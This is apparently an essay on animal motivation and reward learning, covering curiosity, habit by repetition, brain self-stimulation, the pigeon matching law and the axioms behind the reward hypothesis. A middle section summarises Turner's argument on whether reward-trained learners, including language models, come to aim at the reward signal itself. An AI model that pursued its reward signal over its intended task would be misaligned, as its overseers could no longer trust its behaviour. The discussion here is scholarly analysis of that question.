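Suppose a young animal discovers that pushing a stone makes it roll. If the predicted probability of rolling rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, the rewards are 1.61 and 0.59. The rewards stop once the animal has nothing more to learn. Static earns no lasting reward because the updated model predicts it no better than the old one.

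Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, distinguishes curiosity from motives such as hunger. Hunger goes away after a meal and comes back when the body needs food. Curiosity about a particular thing should go away once the animal has learned about it, and come back only if the animal forgets.

Some experiments with mice do not fit this pattern. Mice seek out highly variable lights or sounds, and this preference lasts or even grows after they know what to expect. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, take this as evidence that animals seek variety as well as knowledge. But the same behaviour could come from an inborn reward specifically for changing lights and sounds. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test whether mice also prefer variety in smells, textures and places.

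General curiosity also failed to reproduce a simple behaviour of young zebrafish. If a fish is held still, so that swimming does not change what it sees, it soon gives up, rests for a while and then tries again. In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) gave a virtual fish four standard kinds of curiosity, including surprise and learning progress. With each kind, the fish eventually swam all the time or not at all.

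A fifth method did produce the switching. It compared the fish's current model of the world with a stored model of how swimming normally changes what a fish sees. The reward was based on how far the mismatch between the two was from its recent average, with a penalty for effort. This virtual fish also best matched brain recordings from real zebrafish. But the stored model came from earlier training, in which the researchers had rewarded the fish for holding its position against a current and then resting. This form of curiosity therefore relied on knowledge the fish had gained with the help of a hand-made reward.

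Kutscher and colleagues had more success with a general rule in fruit flies. They trained a virtual fly with 20 different objectives, none of which rewarded it for food or any other outside goal. They compared its movements in the dark with those of nine real flies walking on a ball. With nine of the 20 objectives, the virtual fly either never turned or turned in only one direction.

The best objective rewarded the virtual fly for developing several distinct ways of behaving:

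*r* = ln(probability of guessing the current way of behaving from what the fly senses) − ln(probability of the chosen action)

The first part favours ways of behaving that are easy to tell apart, and the second favours variety within each. The nine ways of behaving the researchers tested differed in their bias towards left or right turns, much as the nine real flies did.

The match extended to brain activity. In real flies, activity in one brain region 8 to 15 seconds before a turn predicted its direction with 66.5% accuracy. Activity in the virtual fly's network did so with 82.1% accuracy, but the virtual fly's turns were also easier to predict from its earlier movements (74.7%, compared with 60.5% in real flies).

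This is good evidence that one general objective can explain how flies wander when they have nothing particular to do, but it does not show that the same objective could explain feeding or courtship. The setup also made it easier for the virtual fly to behave like a real one, because it chose from only seven movements, such as walking forward, turning left and grooming, which the researchers had built from recordings of real flies.

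### Doing what one did before

The simplest proposed principle is repetition, which needs neither reward nor curiosity. Besides the law of effect, Thorndike proposed a law of exercise, under which an action becomes more likely just because the animal has done it before. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig used this idea to build a computer model of habit, described in the Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019). The model's learning rule has the same form as the action prediction error found at the tail of the striatum, so each repetition strengthens the habit whether or not it brings a reward.

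Habits based on repetition could explain why a rat with very long training keeps pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes the usual model-free account, in which the rat relies on an outdated stored value. Shenhav argues that if habits depended on value, learning the new value should be enough to change them. Suppose the rat presses 20 more times and gets only unwanted pellets. Its stored value for pressing should fall each time, but a habit based on repetition should get stronger.

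Experiments with people support a role for repetition. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response independently of its value. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and these were largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports that a model in which habits grow only through repetition explained how people learned sequences of actions.

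Repetition cannot explain why an animal does something for the first time, or why it repeats useful actions more than useless ones. Miller and colleagues' model therefore needs a second system that chooses actions based on their expected outcomes. Repetition could replace value in an established habit, but reward is still needed to explain why the habit began.

### A squirrel's first autumn

We can compare these six principles with a set of many evolved rewards by considering a squirrel born in spring that buries nuts in its first autumn. It has plenty to eat and has never lived through a winter. Each idea can explain the burying, but only if we assume something extra about the squirrel.

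| Principle | Why the squirrel buries a nut | What it must already have |
|---|---|---|
| One simple reward, such as less hunger | It will be less hungry in winter | Knowledge that food will run short and that buried nuts will last |
| Homeostasis | It will avoid a future energy shortage | An energy setpoint and the same knowledge of winter |
| Active inference | It expects to have food in winter, or simply to see nuts go into the ground | The right preferences and, in the first case, knowledge of winter |
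| Maximum occupancy | It will stay alive and keep more options open | Knowledge that it could starve and that buried nuts would prevent this |
| Curiosity | Digging and hiding nuts produce new experiences | A reason to choose burying over other new experiences, and to carry on once it is familiar |
| Repetition | It has buried nuts before | A reason to bury the first few |
| Many evolved rewards | Burying a nut produces a reward signal | A way to recognise nuts, and a circuit that makes burying them rewarding |

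Several of these explanations require the squirrel to know about winter, which it cannot have learned from its own life. Greater patience would not solve this. With a discount factor of 0.977 per day, a nut eaten 100 days later would keep a tenth of its value, but the squirrel can discount only a meal it already expects.

Selection could supply the missing information without a reward, by giving squirrels an inborn expectation of winter or a reflex to bury the first few nuts until burying becomes a habit. But a reward for burying, like the reward for opening boxes in Singh and colleagues' simulation, would keep reinforcing the behaviour through months in which it brought no food. Byrnes favours such a reward and places it in the steering subsystem.

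### Where a short formula keeps its complexity

The formula for active inference can look short because the details are in the agent's preferences. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid has 25 squares and 31 possible energy levels, so a full list of preferences would contain 775 probabilities. They needed only two different values because their agent only had to avoid running out of energy. To make an agent bury nuts without knowing about winter, the researchers would have to distinguish a nut in the paw from a nut in the soil and give the second a higher probability, which would be just as specific as a reward for burying.

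Much of the detail in the fly simulation was built into the body, which could already walk and turn. The curiosity rule only had to organise these movements, not discover them among all the ways six legs can move. The senses also matter, because what counts as new depends on what an animal can tell apart. If two oak trees look alike to a squirrel but smell different, a rule that rewards novelty would send it to both only if it used smell to distinguish them.

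How widely an agent travels can also depend on its environment. The agent in the four rooms could travel widely because every room had food. With food in only one room, it would have had to return there whenever it needed to eat, and it might have travelled no more widely than the agent rewarded for food.

We would still learn something important if one short formula explained the behaviour of flies, fish and mice once we knew their bodies and senses. A reward for burying nuts also depends on paws, a sense of smell and soft ground, so a fair comparison must count such details for both the short formula and the complex reward function.

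Related species would make this comparison easier. Suppose two species of squirrel live in the same wood and have similar bodies and senses, but one buries its nuts separately and the other piles them in one hole. If young squirrels store nuts as their own species does even when the other species raises them, the difference must be inherited. A principle shared by both species cannot explain it unless they also differ in something else they inherit.

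### Experiments that could tell them apart

The idea of many evolved rewards has the opposite weakness. A theorist can add a new reward for every behaviour and so explain anything. It becomes testable only if the reward predicts something else about the animal. Several experiments could separate it from the simpler principles:

- **No shortage.** Researchers could raise squirrels with plenty of food all year. If burying depends on learning that food runs short, these squirrels should bury little. An evolved reward predicts that they will bury nuts anyway, but so does an inborn expectation of winter.
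- **No benefit.** Researchers could therefore also remove every buried nut, so that burying never leads to food. A squirrel that buries nuts in order to eat them later should learn to stop. One that finds burying rewarding in itself should continue.
- **Familiar nuts.** Curiosity predicts that squirrels will lose interest in burying once it teaches them nothing new, and start again if the soil or the nuts change. A reward for burying could last, or return each autumn.
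- **Different amounts of practice.** Some squirrels could bury five nuts and others 500, with equal success. If repetition drives the behaviour, the second group should find it much harder to stop when burying no longer helps.
- **More things to do.** Well-fed animals could choose between two equally safe places, one of which allows more kinds of action. Under maximum occupancy, they should prefer that place whatever the actions are. Under a set of evolved rewards, it should matter whether the actions include digging, climbing or playing.

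Maximum occupancy predicts that animals behave more variably when they are well fed, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote found the same pattern in their active inference agent. Showing this pattern in animals would therefore not be enough to distinguish the two theories.

Researchers could also silence a single brain circuit. If burying has its own reward, silencing the right circuit should stop a squirrel from wanting to bury nuts but leave it just as hungry, curious and able to dig. Damage to a general drive for variety or knowledge should not remove only the desire to bury. Active inference could still explain the result as the loss of one of the squirrel's preferences. To separate that account from evolved rewards, an experiment would need to test how the squirrel handles uncertainty, for example by offering a choice between one good burial site and an even chance of two equally good ones.

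## Does an animal trained by reward maximise reward?

How rewards affect an animal's behaviour is a separate question from whether it has one reward or hundreds. Maximising reward can mean getting as much of it as possible or aiming at it, and reward can strengthen an animal's behaviour without the animal doing either.

Suppose a rat can go left to a corridor with one pellet or right to a corridor with ten. It is equally likely to go either way at first. Whenever it finds food, its probability of taking that corridor again moves a fifth of the way towards 1. After one trip to the left, the probability of going left is 0.6, and after ten in a row it is about 0.95, so reward is strengthening the behaviour. But about 5% of such rats would never go right, and would get a tenth of the food they could have had. The rule stores only the probability of each turn and doesn't represent pellets or reward,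 so the rat cannot be aiming at either.

A rat that stops pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants must have some representation of the pellets, but it might be trying to get the pellets rather than the reward signal they produce.

### Why reward need not become the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that learners trained by reward usually do not come to aim at it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the achievement that usually brings it to the achievement without the reward. For example, a person who optimised reward would choose the reward signal without the pizza over the pizza without the signal.

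Suppose you go out for pizza with friends. The taste produces a reward signal, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the first bite, probably ones like "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends". If you had been thinking about activating your reward circuitry, the reward would have strengthened that thought too, but reward does not automatically create such thoughts.

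One objection is that training favours whatever earns the most reward, so it should favour learners that aim at reward. Turner replies that training equally favours learners that aim at anything that always comes with reward. If every reward comes from pizza, a learner that aims at pizza earns just as much. Natural selection likewise favoured fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness.

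Another objection is that some learning algorithms provably reach the best policy, but the proofs assume that the learner tries everything often enough. If the proofs applied to people, the high reward of a drug on the other side of the world would raise the value they assign to each step towards it, until they set off to find it. Turner points out that real learners do not explore this thoroughly, and that an agent that already cares about something has a reason to avoid experiences that would make it care only about reward.

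The essay mainly concerns model-free systems that adjust a policy directly. Critics reply that systems that plan are different. A Go program that searches ahead for wins will sacrifice stones if it finds that doing so wins, even if capturing stones usually led to reward in the past. A planner that scores every imagined future by its predicted reward is pursuing reward, or at least its own prediction of reward. Turner accepts this for an idealised planner, and suspects that the answer depends on how much of an agent's decision comes from search at the time.

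This reply is strong for a planner that understands where its reward comes from. A rat does not know that it has reward circuitry, so it can plan for pellets but not for the signal itself. People can know that a drug would be intensely rewarding, and most still do not seek it out. However, Turner thinks that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This suggests that they care about something close to reward, though pleasure and the reward signal may not be the same thing.

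Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, that a learner cannot aim at reward early in training because it does not yet know about reward. Language models learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. The argument still holds for people, who come to value their friends and interests long before they learn about the brain's reward system.

### Rats that stimulate their own brains

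Researchers can give an animal a reward signal without any food or drink. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, recount how James Olds and Peter Milner discovered this in the 1950s. Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received electrical brain stimulation. He and Milner then built an apparatus that let the rat switch on the current, and the rat worked energetically and persistently to do so.

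Mice will also work for light that activates their dopamine neurons. *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* describes eight mice that rarely pressed a lever when it produced only a visual cue. Once each press also triggered about half a second of stimulation, they pressed more and more over the next few sessions. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, three mice changed their lever preference when the researchers switched which lever gave stimulation and which did nothing. They also showed no sign of satiety.

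Simple reinforcement could explain all this, though it may look like the pursuit of pure reward. The rats and mice sought the stimulation only after they had experienced it, so it may have strengthened pressing just as a pellet would. Rats often choose stimulation over food, but that does not meet Turner's definition either, because the food also produces a reward signal. They may just be taking the larger of two rewards.

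A better test would change the stimulation while the rat is away from the lever. *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats* notes that researchers can make the stimulation more or less reinforcing by changing the strength or frequency of the current. They could train a rat to press the lever, give it a much weaker current in another box, and then return it to the lever with the current off. As with pellets that a rat no longer wants, an immediate drop in pressing would show that the rat had been pressing because of what it expected the lever to produce.

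It is also unclear which signal the animals would be maximising. Pallikaras and Shizgal argue that electrical stimulation mainly excites fibres that do not carry dopamine. Researchers once thought that stimulating these fibres was rewarding because they activated dopamine neurons. But a drug that slows the removal of dopamine affected the pursuit of electrical and light stimulation differently. Pallikaras and Shizgal conclude that the two kinds of stimulation influence reward seeking by separate routes that meet further on.

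### Drugs and the "self-described mistake"

Addictive drugs act on some of the same circuits. *Heroin and its metabolites* reports that heroin and morphine both enhance rats' self-stimulation. Many people with an addiction want to quit, though we might expect them to judge the drug worth taking if they simply aimed at whatever gave them the most reward. In *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Palod, Baths and colleagues (2025) discuss a "self-described mistake", in which people respond strongly to a drug although they say they value it little.

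Their model explains this with several levels of control, from abstract plans down to specific movements. Each level learns partly from the values one level up. Because drugs raise dopamine directly, the model adds a fixed bonus, *d*, to the prediction error for choices that lead to the drug:

δ = ordinary prediction error + *d*

In a simplified version of the example, food and a drug are each worth 15, but the drug brings a punishment of 10 one step later. Suppose that *d* is 3 and that the most abstract of three levels values the drug correctly.

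| Discount factor | Food, all levels | Drug, abstract plan | Drug, middle level | Drug, movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

With steep discounting, the abstract plan favours food while the lowest level favours the drug. This fits evidence that people with addictions discount future rewards more steeply than others, although the model does not show whether steep discounting leads to addiction or addiction leads to steep discounting.

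Whether such a person maximises reward depends on how we count the bonus, *d*. If *d* is part of the reward signal, the lowest level is choosing the larger reward. If *d* is an error in the calculation, the person is getting less reward than they could. The person's own judgement and the distinction between wanting and liking both support the second reading. Either way, the drug can reinforce drug taking in someone who is not trying to maximise reward.

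### Pigeons that match

Experiments with ordinary food test more directly whether animals get as much reward as they can. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein found that pigeons tend to divide their choices in proportion to the rewards they get from each option. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* gives this matching law as

*B*₁/(*B*₁ + *B*₂) = *R*₁/(*R*₁ + *R*₂)

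Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the rates at which the animal chooses the two options, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rates at which it gets rewards from them. If 70% of a pigeon's food comes from the left key, about 70% of its pecks go there. Researchers have since found matching in flies, mice, rats, monkeys and people (Guo and Hermundstad, 2025, *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*).

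Matching can bring an animal less food than the best policy would. Suppose a pigeon pecks once a second and can choose between two keys. Each peck on the "ratio" key has a 4% chance of bringing food. On the "interval" key, food becomes available again an average of 50 seconds after the pigeon last took it, and stays available until the pigeon pecks that key.

| | Matching | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
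| Share of pecks on the interval key | 48% | 8% |
| Chance of food per peck on the interval key | 4% | 20% |
| Rewards per hour from the interval key | 69 | 58 |
| Rewards per hour from the ratio key | 75 | 132 |
| Total rewards per hour | 144 | 190 |

A pigeon that matches would get more food by visiting the interval key only occasionally, even though its pecks on either key have the same 4% chance of food. Most of the food it gets from the interval key would still have been there for a later peck, so one more peck there adds only 0.0016 of a reward on average, compared with 0.04 on the ratio key.

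Sakai and Fukai (2008) proved in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* that a method for maximising average reward will lead to matching if it ignores how past choices affect later outcomes. An animal can therefore adjust its behaviour to its rewards sensibly and still settle on a policy that gets it less food than it could have had.

Real pigeons have lost about this much. Herrnstein and colleagues found in 1979 that pigeons on such keys lost about 60 rewards an hour by matching, according to a summary by the Behaviorist Book Club. In 1990 Herrnstein concluded that maximisation is a guide to how we should behave to get the most reward, but fails as a description of what we do.

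Defenders of maximisation replied that pigeons might also value rest, which an interval key allows because food becomes available again without any pecking. *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules* (1983) reports an experiment that mostly removed this advantage. Pecks on one key counted only towards that key's food, while pecks on the other counted towards the food on both. Maximisation predicts that pigeons should favour the second key, and they did, so the wider effects of their choices do influence them.

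Matching is also often the best policy. If both keys are interval keys, even the poorer one is worth an occasional visit, because food will eventually be waiting there. Guo and Hermundstad showed mathematically that matching is optimal in many environments where all the options refill in the same way, but can be suboptimal where they refill differently. Animals often choose the better option less than matching predicts. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* notes that they often get less reward as a result.

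### Good enough, and different from one another

Finding the best policy takes time, which may explain why animals match instead of maximising. *Matching provides efficient decisions* compares matching with maximising in simulations with 2 to 10 interval options. After evaluating the options once, a matching agent collected 86.7% of the possible gain. A maximising agent needed an average of 29 evaluations to do as well.

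In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon argued that animals "satisfice", meaning that they look for something good enough instead of the best. A satisficing squirrel takes the first tree hole that is dry and deep enough. Inspecting more holes takes time and energy, so stopping early might earn the most reward overall. But to maximise reward, the squirrel would have to work out the best moment to stop, which may be harder than choosing a hole. By using a simple threshold, it avoids this calculation and may come close to the best result without maximising anything.

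Comparing animals with one best policy also hides how much they differ from one another. In *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) object that reinforcement learning models usually present only the best learner or the average one. Natural selection acts on lasting differences between individual animals, so treating those differences as noise discards important information.

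Animals with the same learning rule can come to behave differently through luck. Suppose several squirrels each visit a new wood that has food on half of all days. Those that arrive on an empty day may never go back, so they never learn that the wood often has food. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after someone who burns a hand on one stove and then avoids them all. Animals can also differ because goals such as speed and accuracy conflict. A fast, careless forager and a slow, accurate one may do equally well, in which case there is no single best policy.

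Govoni and colleagues give the example of a worker honeybee, which moves from cleaning and nursing to foraging as it ages. How well it does depends on its history and on what the other bees are doing, and the best division of work changes by the hour. The example is part of an argument for a research programme, not an experimental result. Individual differences alone do not refute maximisation, because animals may have different reward functions or different but equally good policies. It would count against maximisation if some animals could get more of what they themselves find rewarding by copying others.

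### Can one number express any goal?

So far we have assumed that an animal's goals can be written as a single reward. Richard Sutton proposed that all goals can be described this way, as maximising the expected total of one number. This idea is known as the reward hypothesis.

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

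| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Valuing justice and mercy with no way to compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two prospects does not change which is better | Getting food while keeping average risk below a limit |
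| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing even the smallest chance of death for any amount of food |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on the event | Wanting to do today whatever one did not do yesterday |

The last axiom makes it possible to give out the reward one step at a time. If *t* is an event and *h* is the history after it, then

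value of (*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × value of *h*

Suppose a squirrel values one winter 10 more than another, and the discount factor γ for a rainy day is 0.9. If the same rainy day comes before each winter, the difference in value should shrink to 9. The discount factor can vary from one event to another, so the theorem also covers rewards without discounting.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw attention to the goals that these axioms exclude and suggest being open to other ways of describing those goals. The theorem concerns only which goals a reward can express, so an animal could have a goal that satisfies all five axioms and still pursue it badly.

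### The squirrel's limit on risk

Hamidi and Deacon trace the problem with survival limits to the independence axiom. The squirrel in the earlier example wants as many nuts as possible but must keep its average risk at or below 2%. Foraging brings four nuts at a 4% risk, while staying in the nest brings no nuts and carries no risk.

If the squirrel has to choose one option outright, it should choose the nest, because foraging exceeds the risk limit. Now suppose a coin flip keeps it in the nest on tails and lets it choose on heads. Averaged over both outcomes, foraging on heads brings two nuts at a risk of 2%, which is within the limit, while staying in the nest brings none. The squirrel should now prefer foraging, although the coin has added the same chance of ending up in the nest to both options. Its preference has reversed, so no single reward can represent its goal.

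One reply is to put more information into the state representation, which works for some goals. Suppose an animal wants a steady supply of food and prefers a large meal only after a small one. A reward based on the present meal alone cannot express this preference, but one that also depends on the previous meal can. Bowling and colleagues show that adding information to the state solves a similar problem with goals that penalise variable rewards.

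For the squirrel, we could add a count of the days on which it has foraged, and make nuts unrewarding after 50 days out of 100. It would then forage on half the days, but we would have changed its goal from a limit on average risk to a limit on days. With only one day to live, the original squirrel could still toss a coin, and the count could not determine whether it should. The independence axiom is about the probabilities of outcomes, so describing each outcome in more detail does not remove the squirrel's violation of it.

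The reply is more convincing for limits inside the body. An animal dies when its temperature, water or energy passes a limit, and its state can include all three. The reward can then fall steeply with further losses as the limit approaches, much as homeostatic theories propose. The body cannot measure an average risk across many possible lives in this way. Hamidi and Deacon show that one kind of limit would rule out a single reward, but we do not know whether animals have limits of that kind.

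They also argue that completeness fails for evolution, because species in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no common ranking. This seems less relevant to an individual animal, since a grasshopper can still prefer one blade of grass to another.

### Inferring reward from behaviour

Even if a reward could express all of an animal's goals, we would still need to know what that reward is. Researchers often infer it from the animal's behaviour, but any fixed policy is optimal for some reward, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out. One such reward gives +1 when the agent does what the policy specifies and −1 when it does anything else. With rewards defined this way, even a squirrel that runs in circles until it starves counts as maximising reward.

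Less extreme versions are harder to spot. *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors* (Stagner, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) reviews repeated findings that pigeons prefer an option that signals whether food is coming, even when it yields less food over time. The pigeons fail to maximise food, but they may still be maximising reward if information is itself rewarding to them.

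Researchers can test whether an animal maximises reward by estimating the reward in one situation and using the same estimate to predict behaviour in another. For example, they could measure how many extra pecks a pigeon will make for an informative signal, then predict how much food it will give up for the same signal in a new task. If they need a different value for information each time, saying that the pigeon maximises reward only redescribes the results.

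One such test uses effort. Prelec (1983) pointed out that an extra peck typically adds far less food on an interval key than on a ratio key. If an interval key refills after an average of 60 seconds and a pigeon pecks it once a second, an extra peck adds about 0.00027 of a reward. On a ratio key that pays once in 50 pecks, an extra peck adds 0.02, about 75 times as much. If the smaller gain is enough to make the pigeon peck, it must hardly mind the effort, so it should peck the ratio key about as fast as it can.

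Prelec (1982) argued that animals respond too little to such differences, and that this is evidence against any theory that animals maximise value, even if value includes more than food. A defender of maximisation could assume that the effort of pecking rises steeply with speed, but would then have to show that the same assumption predicts how fast the pigeon pecks on other schedules.

Passing such tests would show that an animal comes close to maximising a particular reward in those tasks, but not that it aims at the reward, because different motives can produce identical behaviour, as Turner notes. A pigeon with well-adjusted habits could peck in the same way as one that had worked out how to get the most food. To tell them apart, researchers would again have to change what the food is worth to the pigeon, or how the keys work, and test the pigeon before new rewards retrain it.
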